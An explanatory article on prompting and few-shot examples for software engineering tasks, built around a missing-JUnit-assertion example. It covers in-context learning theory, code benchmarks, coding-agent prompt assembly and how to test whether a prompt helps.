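# Prompting and Few-Shot Examples for Software Engineering Tasks: What They Achieve and Where They Fail

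## What prompting is and how it came to be used for software tasks

Prompting means getting a language model to do a task by describing the task, or showing solved examples of it, in the text given to the model. This text, called the prompt, includes any instructions, examples, source code and documents. Prompting does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Software developers prompt models to write functions, fix bugs, translate code between languages, complete tests and review changes, often using a model that was not trained specifically for the task.

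### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's coding tool, describes the same cycle. Software turns the prompt into integers, the model produces more integers one at a time, and software turns those back into text.

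Any task with text at both ends fits this scheme. Let F stand for a piece of code with a gap in it, and let A = a₁, a₂, …, aₙ be the tokens that should fill the gap. The model's probability for A is then a product of single steps:

p(A | F) = p(a₁ | F) × p(a₂ | F, a₁) × … × p(aₙ | F, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

*Improving Deep Assertion Generation via Fine-Tuning Retrieval-Augmented Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) defines assertion generation, a testing task, as finding the assertion A with the highest probability given the input F. Prompting changes F, while training changes the probability function p.

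Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and its weights are adjusted slightly after each batch of errors. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets and may well follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights for a particular task. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on a wide range of requests paired with good responses, after which the model tends to carry out a request instead of continuing it. Instruction tuning made a large difference on code in models from a few years ago. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the base version of DeepSeek-Coder 33B, an open Chinese code model, scored 50.3% on a set of short Python problems, while the instruction-tuned version scored 69.2%.

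### A running example: the missing assertion

A unit test is a small program that runs one piece of code and checks the outcome. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Test Assertion Generation via Diverse Perspective Aggregation*, divide it into a test prefix, which sets up the situation and calls the method under test, and one or more assertions, which state what should then be true. The task is to write the assertion when the method and the prefix are already there. Here it is as a zero-shot prompt, one that describes the task and gives no solved cases:

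```
Write the missing assertion for this JUnit test.

Method:
int freeSeats() {
    return capacity - booked;
}
Test:
void testFreeSeatsAfterBooking() {
    Room room = new Room(10);
    room.book(3);
    // assertion goes here
}
Assertion:
```

The model receives an instruction, a method and an unfinished test. A good answer is `assertEquals(7, room.freeSeats());`. Wang and colleagues call `assertEquals` the assertion function, 7 the expected value and `room.freeSeats()` the actual value. The prompt doesn't specify the form of the answer, so the model might instead return `assertTrue(room.freeSeats() == 7);`, which checks the same thing, or a rewritten version of the whole test, or a paragraph of explanation. The prompt also omits the code of the constructor and of `book`, so the model has to infer from the names that 10 is the capacity and that three seats are now taken.

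A few-shot prompt includes a small number of solved cases, or worked examples. With two of them the prompt becomes:

```
Write the missing assertion for each JUnit test.

Method:
boolean isEmpty() { return items.size() == 0; }
Test:
void testNewCart() {
    Cart cart = new Cart();
    // assertion goes here
}
Assertion:
assertTrue(cart.isEmpty());

Method:
String fullName() { return first + " " + last; }
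Test:
void testFullName() {
    Person p = new Person("Ada", "Byron");
    // assertion goes here
}
Assertion:
assertEquals("Ada Byron", p.fullName());

Method:
int freeSeats() {
    return capacity - booked;
}
Test:
void testFreeSeatsAfterBooking() {
    Room room = new Room(10);
    room.book(3);
    // assertion goes here
}
Assertion:
```

The model still receives a single run of text and still doesn't have the constructor. But it now has a pattern to continue, which is a single line with no commentary and the expected value first. When a prompt changes a model's behavior without changing its weights, the effect is called in-context learning.

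Neural networks were trained for this task before models were prompted to do it. *On Learning Meaningful Assert Statements for Unit Test Cases* (Watson, Tufano and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained only for this task, on Java tests from GitHub, which reproduced the developer's assertion exactly in 31% of cases. Three years later, in *Retrieval-Based Prompt Selection for Code-Related Few-Shot Learning*, Nashid, Sintaha and Mesbah gave the same kind of problem to a version of OpenAI's Codex model, using a template much like the one above. Over 18,815 tests, the zero-shot prompt never produced an exact match. Adding one randomly chosen example raised the figure to 44.41%, compared with 17.66% for Watson and colleagues' network on the same unaltered source code. A more lenient count, which ignored stray parentheses and swapped arguments, gave 14.42% without an example and 47.64% with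 one. The example therefore helped with more than these small differences, though an answer in entirely the wrong form would fail both counts.

Generating test assertions is still difficult. AssertMate, built by Wang and colleagues in 2026, combines several differently prompted attempts with program analysis. On real Java projects, about 77% of its assertions compiled and 60% passed. Part of the difficulty is that a developer or tool must decide what is worth checking before working out the expected value. Wang and colleagues give the example of a calculator whose "clear all" method empties the screen and also resets a button. An earlier ChatGPT-based tool's first answer checked the button but not the screen.

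### Three results from 2020 and 2021

Until 2020, people usually fine-tuned a model on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of labelled examples to do a language task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested whether the examples could go into the prompt instead. They trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and gave it each task as an instruction alone, with one worked example, or with as many as would fit. Its context window, the most text it could handle at once, was 2,048 tokens, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The best fine-tuned model that also answered without looking up documents scored 60.5%.

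Brown and colleagues were more cautious about few-shot prompting than many readers, who concluded that a handful of examples could replace a training set. On Natural Questions, a question-answering test, few-shot GPT-3 scored 29.9%, compared with 36.6% for a fine-tuned model. The researchers also left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from its prompt or recognises one from its pretraining.

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) applied few-shot prompting to code. For its benchmark, MBPP, crowdworkers wrote 974 small Python problems, each with a short description, a solution and three tests. The prompt showed a few solved problems and then a new one with its tests. The largest model in the study, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, solved 59.6% of the problems, although its pretraining data included source code only where it happened to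 appear on web pages. This suggested that a general model could write small programs from a sentence of English and a few examples.

Austin and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any one of 80 attempts passed the tests, and only about 17% of individual attempts did. They estimated that the solutions to roughly one in eight of the solved problems would have failed harsher tests. The model solved 43.2% of the problems when the prompt gave only the function's name in place of the tests, 55.2% with one test, and 58.4% with three, so tests beyond the first made little difference. The choice of worked examples mattered much more. The model solved about 60% of the problems with the best set tried, and far fewer with many other sets. Fine-tuning on just 374 problems added about ten percentage points at most model sizes.

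The third result came from OpenAI a month before Google's. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Codex model and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Each prompt contains a function's signature and a docstring (a comment that describes what the function should do), and the model writes the body. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and GPT-3 solved none.

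That measure is pass@1, the share of problems for which a single attempt passes all the tests. Its general form, pass@k, allows k attempts and counts a problem as solved if any of them passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k samples drawn at random all fail. If 20 of 200 samples pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%. Codex scored 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. Google's 59.6% is also a score from multiple attempts.

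Through Codex, people became convinced that describing a function in a comment was a practical way to program, and a production version of it ran GitHub Copilot, the code-completion product. Codex is weaker evidence for prompting than its reputation suggests. GPT-3 and Codex were tested on the same problems, but OpenAI had fine-tuned Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, and this extra training supplied the ability that the prompt drew on. Scores have risen considerably since then, and by 2024 an open model with 33 billion weights had reached 79.9% on HumanEval. Researchers now tend to test on real bug reports in whole repositories.

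### The tasks and their inputs and outputs

Much of the research since has consisted of carrying the same procedure to one software task after another. Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?*, compared fourteen ways of prompting over ten tasks, among them defect detection, translation, summarisation and the writing of assertions. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL4SE*, a benchmark of what different kinds of context contribute, include code review. The main tasks look like this:

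| Task | Input | Output | Common checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | A description, often with a signature or tests | A function or a larger piece of code | Running tests; overlap with a reference solution |
| Program repair | Faulty code, often with an error message | Corrected code | Running tests; comparison with the developer's fix |
| Translation | Code in one programming language | Equivalent code in another | Running tests; overlap with a reference translation |
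| Summarisation | A function or file | A short description in prose | Overlap with a human-written description |
| Test writing | A method, sometimes with the start of a test | A whole test or a missing assertion | Compiling and running it; comparison with the developer's version |
| Code review | A proposed change | Comments, or a verdict on the change | Agreement with human reviewers |
| Defect detection | A piece of code | Yes or no, sometimes with the kind of defect | Share of correct answers |

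Prompts for the same task can include different inputs, which affects how hard the task is. Nashid and colleagues' program repair prompts included the faulty JavaScript along with the name of the violated rule, the error message and the offending line, all from an automatic checker. Repair would have been harder with the code alone.

Four of the seven tasks produce code that a computer can run. Researchers have nonetheless often relied on text-overlap scores, such as BLEU and CodeBLEU, which compare the output with a reference text without running it. Santana Junior and colleagues scored generation, translation and bug fixing this way, although a correct program can score lower because its variable names differ from those in the reference.

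### What a coding agent sends to the model in 2026

In the studies above, researchers wrote the whole prompt, but a developer who uses a coding agent writes very little of it. A coding agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, reading files, editing code and running commands until it determines that the task is done. The program around the model assembles the prompt. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness.

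OpenAI's agent is also called Codex, and the shared name causes enough confusion that its standing instructions, as *PEEK* (2026) reproduces them, specify that the word does not mean "the old Codex language model". According to Bolin, the Codex agent's first prompt in a conversation contains these items, in order:

1. a system message, which OpenAI's server controls;
2. definitions of the available tools, such as one that runs shell commands, each with a description and its parameters;
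3. standing instructions written for the particular model;
4. a description of what the agent may do without asking, including the folders it may write to;
5. the developer's own general instructions, if there are any;
6. guidance from context files such as AGENTS.md, which a project keeps for agents, and from skills, which are packaged procedures;
7. the current folder and the type of shell;
8. the request that the developer typed.

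A product's system prompt is the set of standing instructions it places before the user's request. *Arbiter* (2026) measured three system prompts in March: about 78,000 characters for Anthropic's Claude Code, 27,000 for Google's Gemini CLI with every optional section switched on, and 22,000 for the Codex agent. Bolin's sample request, to add an architecture diagram to a README file, is 44 characters long, or 1/500 the length of the shortest system prompt.

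The prompt then grows as the agent works. The model outputs either a final message or a request to use a tool. For a tool request, the agent runs the tool, appends the result to everything sent so far and queries the model again, perhaps hundreds of times before it hands control back to the developer. This is practical partly because each prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one, which lets the server reuse earlier computation. It also requires a much larger context window than GPT-3 had. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) lists context windows of 200,000 tokens for Claude Code and 272,000 for the Codex agent in its tests early this year. As the window fills, both agents replace the history with a summary.

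Hu and colleagues describe a shift of research interest from prompt engineering, which means writing the request, to context engineering, which covers finding, arranging and trimming all the other material the model receives. A long system prompt doesn't necessarily make a good agent. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest of the eleven agents whose source code Barbaste and colleagues examined, has about 100 lines of code, a single prompt template and one tool. Its results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though the results come from different models and dates. Barbaste and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Lin and colleagues had software revise an agent, then tested the revised parts separately. The gains came from the tools, the long-term memory and the code between model and tools, and the system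 prompt alone did not produce them.

With such an agent, the developer in the running example might type only "finish the seat-booking test", without including the method or the test. The agent searches the repository and opens the files, so the Java code that made up most of the zero-shot prompt reaches the model as tool output. If the agent opens the file that defines `Room`, the model also receives the constructor and `book`, and no longer has to guess what the 10 means.

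## Judging whether a prompt can reach the task

In the running example, the model had learned Java and JUnit in pretraining and lacked only the code of `Room`. A team that writes its tests in a private language, or against a library released last week, has to supply much more in its prompt. Researchers disagree about how much a prompt can supply, starting with what a model takes from worked examples.

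### Choosing among tasks the model already knows

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treated worked examples as evidence about which task the prompt contains. Pretraining text includes many kinds of document, and a model predicts the next word better if it can work out which kind it has been given. In the paper's example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Ordinary documents don't look like that, but biographies tend to go from a name to a nationality, and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

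Let t stand for a task, x for the new input and y for the output. The prediction is then an average over tasks:

p(y | x, examples) = Σₜ p(y | x, t) × p(t | x, examples)

p(y | x, t) is the probability that the model would give answer y to input x if t were the task. p(t | x, examples) is the weight of task t after the model has processed the prompt. Bayes' rule gives this weight as the task's prior weight times the probability of the examples under that task, rescaled so that the weights of all tasks add up to 1.

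Suppose that the missing-assertion prompt could belong to only two tasks. In the explaining task the text continues with a paragraph of prose, and in the coding task it continues with a bare line of code. Let the explaining task have a prior of 0.9 and the coding task 0.1, and let each worked example have a likelihood of 0.2 under the explaining task and 0.8 under the coding task. After one example, the weight of the coding task is

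(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

Further examples repeat the multiplication:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Weight of the explaining task | Weight of the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Each example multiplies the odds in favour of the coding task by four, so even a task that was very rare in pretraining, with a prior of one in a million, would become more likely than not at the tenth example. If the prior is zero, the task's weight stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains.

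This fits the sharp improvement that Nashid and colleagues got from a single random example. The example probably showed the model which of its existing abilities to use, since one example about unrelated code could hardly have taught it to write assertions.

Xie and colleagues proved a more general version for documents that come from hidden Markov models, which produce text by moving between unobserved states. With n examples, the likelihood of a wrong task relative to the right one is exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. In the case above, r is ln(0.2 / 0.8), or about −1.39, so each example divides the ratio by four. The prompt's format is odd, since no biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and the proof requires the examples to separate the right task from its rivals by more than the confusion this format adds. The proof also assumes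 that pretraining included the right task.

They also tested that assumption by training small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on 1,000 synthetic documents with five underlying patterns. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and the length of each one. With 64 examples, a 16-layer network reached 85% accuracy and a 4-layer network reached 60%. In-context learning failed when the prompts used five patterns from outside the training data.

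The formula is a simplification. Xie and colleagues assume a model that fits its pretraining data perfectly, which makes p(y | x, t) correct by definition. A real model can put all its weight on the right task, such as sorting a list in an obscure language, and still write a program that doesn't work. The formula also takes the list of tasks as given, although tasks share parts. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle an unseen task by combining a meaning and a syntax that never occurred together in pretraining. If so, it is hard to know which tasks have a prior of zero. Language models are also not strictly Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on obtaining statistical priors from language models, cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, under which a Bayesian learner's predictions should not shift on average when it takes in its own predictions as new data.

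### Copied patterns and altered labels

The Bayesian account describes what a model computes but not how. Part of the how is a copying mechanism called induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. These are components of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If `Assertion:` comes before `assertEquals(` twice in a prompt, an induction head makes `assertEquals(` more likely after the third `Assertion:`, whatever the test is about.

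Copying a pattern and doing the task usually produce the same output. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts for which the two outputs differ. One lists arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence outputs 4, and a model that does the arithmetic outputs 8. The researchers tested saved copies of OLMo3, an open model, from many points in its pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on common datasets held steady. The 7-billion-parameter version followed the surface pattern more often.

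A developer using one finished model won't see these swings. But the same copy of OLMo3 could do the task on one dataset and match the pattern on another, so a model's good use of examples in one task is weak evidence that it will use them well in the next.

Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that replacing the correct labels in classification prompts with random ones reduced the accuracy of the models of that time only slightly. This suggested that examples mainly show a model the kind of input, the available labels and the layout. The finding is consistent with the Bayesian account, because Xie and colleagues showed that both the text of the inputs and their pairing with outputs help to identify a task.

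Unlike random labels, flipped labels contain a rule the model can learn. In 2023 Wei and colleagues swapped the positive and negative labels on all the examples in the prompt. Large models could follow the new rule, while small ones kept to the usual meanings. Wen and colleagues ran this test on eight datasets of sentiment and topic labels. On IMDB film reviews, the small OLMo3 models consistently kept the usual labels and the large ones often switched, though again the behavior appeared and disappeared during pretraining.

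Code prompts can also contain the equivalent of flipped labels. If a project defines its own `assertEquals` that takes the actual value first, the reverse of JUnit's order, every example in the prompt contradicts a very large number of public tests. A library that changes what an existing function does creates the same conflict. It may well cause more trouble than a library with entirely new names, because the model has to override a strong tendency as well as learn the new behavior.

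### Selecting a task and learning one

If examples only select among tasks a model learned in pretraining, no prompt can teach it a new one. Experiments on small models give mixed evidence on this. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a GPT-2 model examples of mathematical functions unlike those in its training. The model behaved roughly as if it had taken a function of the kind it was pretrained on and adjusted it to fit the examples. They add that a model trained on several kinds of task tends to use the pretraining function with the lowest error on the new data.

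In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues trained transformers on linear functions. Models trained on a narrow range of functions handled only functions from that range. Once the training functions were diverse enough, the models handled the whole space of linear functions, including regions absent from training. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, cites work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor on classes of function absent from their training.

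These findings conflict less than they seem to, since Goddard and colleagues' new functions were still linear. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) cites a geometric analysis with a similar conclusion, that models may appear to succeed at a new task when it is compatible with structures from pretraining. Commercial models train on far more varied data than any of these small networks, and theory alone can't establish which tasks are compatible with that data.

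*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that running a transformer block with some context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly different weights. The prompt therefore acts like a small update that lasts only as long as the prompt does, even though the stored weights don't change. Such an update could carry something new, but the equivalence doesn't establish how much. Niu et al. (2025) argue in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that in-context learning is more than recall of the training text but less than a self-contained procedure for manipulating symbols.

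*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (De Wynter, 2025) studied the question in full-sized models. In learning theory, a learner has learned a task if its error stays low on new data, even when that data has a different distribution from the examples. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two open models on nine formal tasks, most of them yes-or-no questions about strings, mazes and graphs. The data contained as little natural language as possible, to limit how much the models could use prior knowledge.

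Accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful people usually put in a prompt. Averaged over the four models, the best prompt for spotting a fixed pattern in a string scored 94%, close to the 95% ceiling de Wynter set by mislabelling one entry in twenty. The best prompt for judging whether one string was the reverse of another scored 61%, on test sets where guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy fell as the test data differed more from the examples, most steeply for prompts that asked for intermediate steps.

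Two of the nine tasks are relevant to the running example. Both gave the models a vending machine's prices and a series of payments and purchases. The models checked a stated final balance with 81% accuracy, but they scored 16% when they had to calculate the balance themselves, and extra examples barely helped. Working out the expected value in an assertion often takes the same kind of calculation. De Wynter excluded reasoning models, which go through intermediate steps before answering, and expected them to do better.

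### Unfamiliar languages in a single prompt

Programming languages allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can pose the same problem in a familiar language and an unfamiliar one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) did this with 80 short problems, five models and five esoteric languages, which have strange designs and almost no practical use. Brainfuck has eight commands that act on a strip of memory cells. Befunge-98 programs run on a two-dimensional grid. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and newlines, Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions, and Shakespeare programs are written as plays. Any algorithm that runs in Python can in principle be written in all five. On GitHub, about 685,000 repositories are tagged Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

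Every prompt included the language's documentation, and the few-shot version added three solved programs. A problem counted as solved only if the answer passed six hidden tests. The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the best score from a single prompt was 8.8% (seven of 80 problems), which GPT-5.4 reached on Befunge-98 with three examples. No model solved anything in Whitespace. The examples added at most 0.8 percentage points on average, and sampling eight attempts per problem made little difference. Letting models correct their programs using interpreter output, for up to five rounds, raised the best score to 11.2%. All the problems solved in the esoteric languages came from the easiest of four levels.

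The failures differed by language. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs had compile errors in only 15–20% of cases, but many produced the wrong result. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of its attempts failed before they could run. In the Bayesian formula, the prompt had already identified the task, and the weakness was in p(y | x, t), the model's ability to carry it out.

Rarity is only part of the explanation, since the designers of these languages made them awkward on purpose. Because every prompt included the documentation, the experiment can't show how much it helped.

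Examples help more when a new language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2025 workshop paper by Michael Wang and colleagues in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Pyth combines known operations with a slightly altered syntax, which is the kind of recombination Xie and colleagues had in mind. A company's private configuration language, with ordinary names, lists and conditions, is probably closer to Pyth than to Brainfuck.

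### The same languages with an interpreter

By June 2026, one of the same models had been shown to solve problems in Brainfuck, though the scores available in March might have made this look out of reach. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave coding agents the 80 problems in every language except Unlambda. Each agent could edit files, run programs as often as it liked and submit up to three answers per problem, and it kept its files from one problem to the next. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, including all 80 in Whitespace. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score, 11.3%.

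On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to print the code instead of writing it directly. In one case, Opus submitted a hand-written 1,884-byte Brainfuck program, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. In Python, the agent could name memory cells and reuse working pieces instead of keeping track of them implicitly, as it had to in raw Brainfuck.

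The researchers then forbade generators. Opus's Brainfuck score fell from 64 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29. GPT-5.4 had solved only two from documentation alone, so being able to run programs and keep files probably helped even without generators. JavaScript and Rust also worked as host languages, though Opus did somewhat worse with Rust.

Could a better prompt pass the trick on to weaker agents? The researchers summarised the strategy in writing: use a generator, build reusable parts, test locally, regenerate a faulty part instead of patching it. In a separate condition they also supplied helper code for building generators, with no solved benchmark problems in it. The number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, was as follows:

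| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |

The advice was sound but made almost no difference on Brainfuck. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the helper code when given it but couldn't write it from a description, and Haiku couldn't use it at all. A prompt can describe a strategy without giving the model the skill to carry it out. The helper code worked because it turned most of an unfamiliar task into the familiar one of writing Python.

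The models may have been trained on some code in these languages. The companies behind the strongest models don't publish their training data, so Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the models had never seen the languages. Their results show what the agents could do with languages that are scarce in public code.

### New documentation in the prompt

A new library is usually an easier case than a new language because the syntax is familiar, though the prompt still has to supply names, parameters and rules. The best evidence comes from a broader test, *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which measured how well models use knowledge available only in the prompt. Experts wrote 500 contexts, including product manuals, software documentation, new programming languages and the law of a fictional country. They invented some of the material, altered some real material and took the rest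 from niche or very recent sources. The input averages about 10,000 tokens, and each context has up to twelve tasks.

The model tested without the context solved under 1% of the tasks, so the benchmark depends on the supplied text. With the context, ten models averaged 17.2%, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These figures date from February 2026, and newer models have come out since, so they don't show the limit of what models can learn from a prompt today.

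The scoring is also strict. An answer must satisfy every item on a task's checklist, which has 16.6 items on average. If a model met each item independently with a probability of 92%, it would solve only about a quarter of such tasks. Items aren't really independent, but the example shows how a model can get most details right and still score low. This strictness is reasonable for code, since one missing call can break a program.

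One task, which resembles everyday work with an unfamiliar library, provides documentation for an invented kit for programming delivery drones. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and demands a call to `force_launch_override()`, which isn't in the documentation. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, but its program left out `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the documentation makes mandatory, and never filled in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four checklist items. Checking a function name against the documentation was evidently easier than including everything the job required.

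Dou and colleagues found that 55% of GPT-5.1's failed answers ignored context, 62% misapplied it and 35% had format errors. Many answers had more than one of these faults. The better models ignored the context less often but misapplied it about as often as the others. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%, and all the models did worse as inputs grew longer.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements behind CL-bench tasks to the task or its context, most of them to explicit statements, so missing information was rarely the problem. Yet twelve methods for handling context gave limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt. If a developer's prompt already contains the relevant manual, adding more documents is therefore unlikely to help much.

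Prompting is more likely to help when a task depends on project knowledge that fits in a short passage. Hu and colleagues tested different kinds of context with five models on more than 13,000 samples, mostly from real projects. Worked examples with explanations raised pass@1 in code generation by 5.72% for DeepSeek-V3. Material from the same project raised a text-overlap score for code summaries by 14.78% for GPT-OSS-120B, and a description of the decision procedure raised code review performance by up to 33% for Qwen3-Max. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the tasks use different measures, but their order makes sense. Pretraining covers general code generation thoroughly, but it mixes all projects together, so models learn little about how one team words its comments or judges a change. The study also found that a little relevant context often worked better than a lot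 of redundant context.

None of this evidence includes a separate figure for libraries that have changed since a model was trained. CL-bench includes altered versions of real material, which sometimes conflict with what a model has memorized, but its main results don't separate them from invented material. The closest evidence, from the flipped-label experiments, suggests testing the model directly on the changed behavior.

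### Telling a new format from new knowledge or a new skill

In practice, a developer needs to know whether the model lacks the format, a piece of knowledge or the skill. A few trials on the actual task can usually show which:

1. **List what a correct answer depends on.** Mark whatever a model couldn't have met in public code, such as a private function, a local rule or a recent change to a library. If nothing is marked, the task is probably a familiar one, and the format is the first thing to check.

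2. **Run several cases with a plain instruction and read the failures.** Use the team's own code, since a model may have memorised public problems. If the model writes `assertTrue(room.freeSeats() == 7)` and the team wants `assertEquals`, the content is right and one or two worked examples should fix the form. Calls to functions that don't exist suggest missing knowledge. A well-formed assertion with the wrong expected value is ambiguous: the model may have miscalculated, or the constructor may do something that the prompt doesn't show.

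3. **Pose the same problem in familiar terms.** Ask for the solution in Python, or with a well-known library. If the model succeeds there, the unfamiliar part is what causes the failure. If it fails there too, documentation for the private language won't help.

4. **Add the relevant documentation, then compare results with and without it.** A clear improvement means that the model lacked knowledge and the prompt can supply it. If nothing improves, ask the model to state the rule that its answer broke. A wrong statement suggests that it missed or misread the passage, and a shorter extract may help. If it states the rule correctly and keeps breaking it, the problem is probably skill.

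5. **For anything that has changed, include cases where the old and new behavior give different answers.** With an `assertEquals` that takes the actual value first, a passing test reveals nothing, because 7 equals 7 in either order. Check the order of the arguments in the code itself.

6. **If the model lacks the skill, change the task before lengthening the prompt.** Let an agent run the code, supply working helper functions, or have it generate the unfamiliar language from a familiar one. For a long calculation, let it compute the expected value with a separate program written from the specification, since running the method under test would only copy any bug into the assertion. If a strong agent still fails with these aids, further training on the language becomes worth considering.

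## Testing whether a prompt helps

A few trials can reveal what a model lacks, but they are weak evidence that one prompt is better than another. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) compared two agent configurations on five tasks. One led by 0.054 on average, entirely because it led by 0.300 on a single task. When Jarmak ran everything three times, the average lead shrank to 0.0035, and the two configurations tied on that task.

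### The procedure

A developer can avoid this mistake with a small experiment:

1. Write a plain baseline prompt and freeze it, along with the model version, the settings and the tools. The baseline should be what a competent developer would type without any special technique, since almost anything beats a bad prompt.
2. Collect tasks from the team's own work, such as recent changes that came with tests. Decide now what size of improvement would be worth adopting.
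3. Run both prompts on the same tasks, from the same starting state.
4. Repeat every run. Jarmak considers three repeats a workable minimum.
5. Subtract the two results task by task, and draw conclusions from the differences.
6. Record tokens, money and time next to the passes.

The third step requires both sides of the comparison to use the same copy of the repository, as well as the same tasks. In one of Jarmak's own designs, one side received an altered copy and the other received the original, so the results couldn't be paired. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, tested whether packaged procedures help coding agents, and their design is a good model. For each task, they started two identical containers from the same version of a repository, gave the agent the same request in both, and supplied the procedure in only one.

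Cost matters most when the scores are close, but token counts alone don't measure it. AssertMate, Wang and colleagues' tool for writing assertions, used 3.3 times as many tokens as the ChatGPT-based tool it beat, but took only about two seconds longer. It also ran on a small open model, so it wasn't necessarily more expensive.

### Counting passes

Suppose a developer runs N tasks m times each, and let cᵢ be the number of runs that pass on task i. Then

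pass@1 = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ / m)

With ten tasks and three runs each, 18 passes out of 30 give a pass@1 of 60%. This comes from the earlier pass@k formula with k set to 1.

A pass@1 average doesn't show how consistent the results are. A prompt that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50%, and so does a prompt that solves every task half the time. Over five attempts, the first prompt solves the same 50% of the tasks every time. The second solves about 97% of the tasks at least once, but only about 3% all five times. Researchers write the chance that all k attempts pass as pass^k.

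Real agents fall between these extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured an open model, DeepSWE-preview, on the 500 real GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified. The model's pass@1 was 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. The 52.9% is relevant to a team with good tests, which can retry until an attempt passes. For a team that uses the first answer unchecked, the relevant figure is 34.4%. The 15.5% shows how few tasks the model solves reliably.

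### Text overlap and working code

Text-overlap scores are popular because nobody has to run anything. BLEU takes every sequence of one, two, three and four consecutive tokens in the output and finds what share of each length also occurs in the reference text. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty for short outputs. For the seat-booking test, the reference is `assertEquals(7, room.freeSeats());`. Counting punctuation marks as tokens, three possible answers compare with it as follows:

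| Assertion | BLEU | Result on the correct code | Result if the method adds instead of subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assertEquals(3, room.freeSeats());` | 0.74 | Fails | Fails |
| `assertTrue(room.freeSeats() == 7);` | 0.43 | Passes | Fails |
| `assertTrue(room.freeSeats() > 0);` | 0.42 | Passes | Passes |

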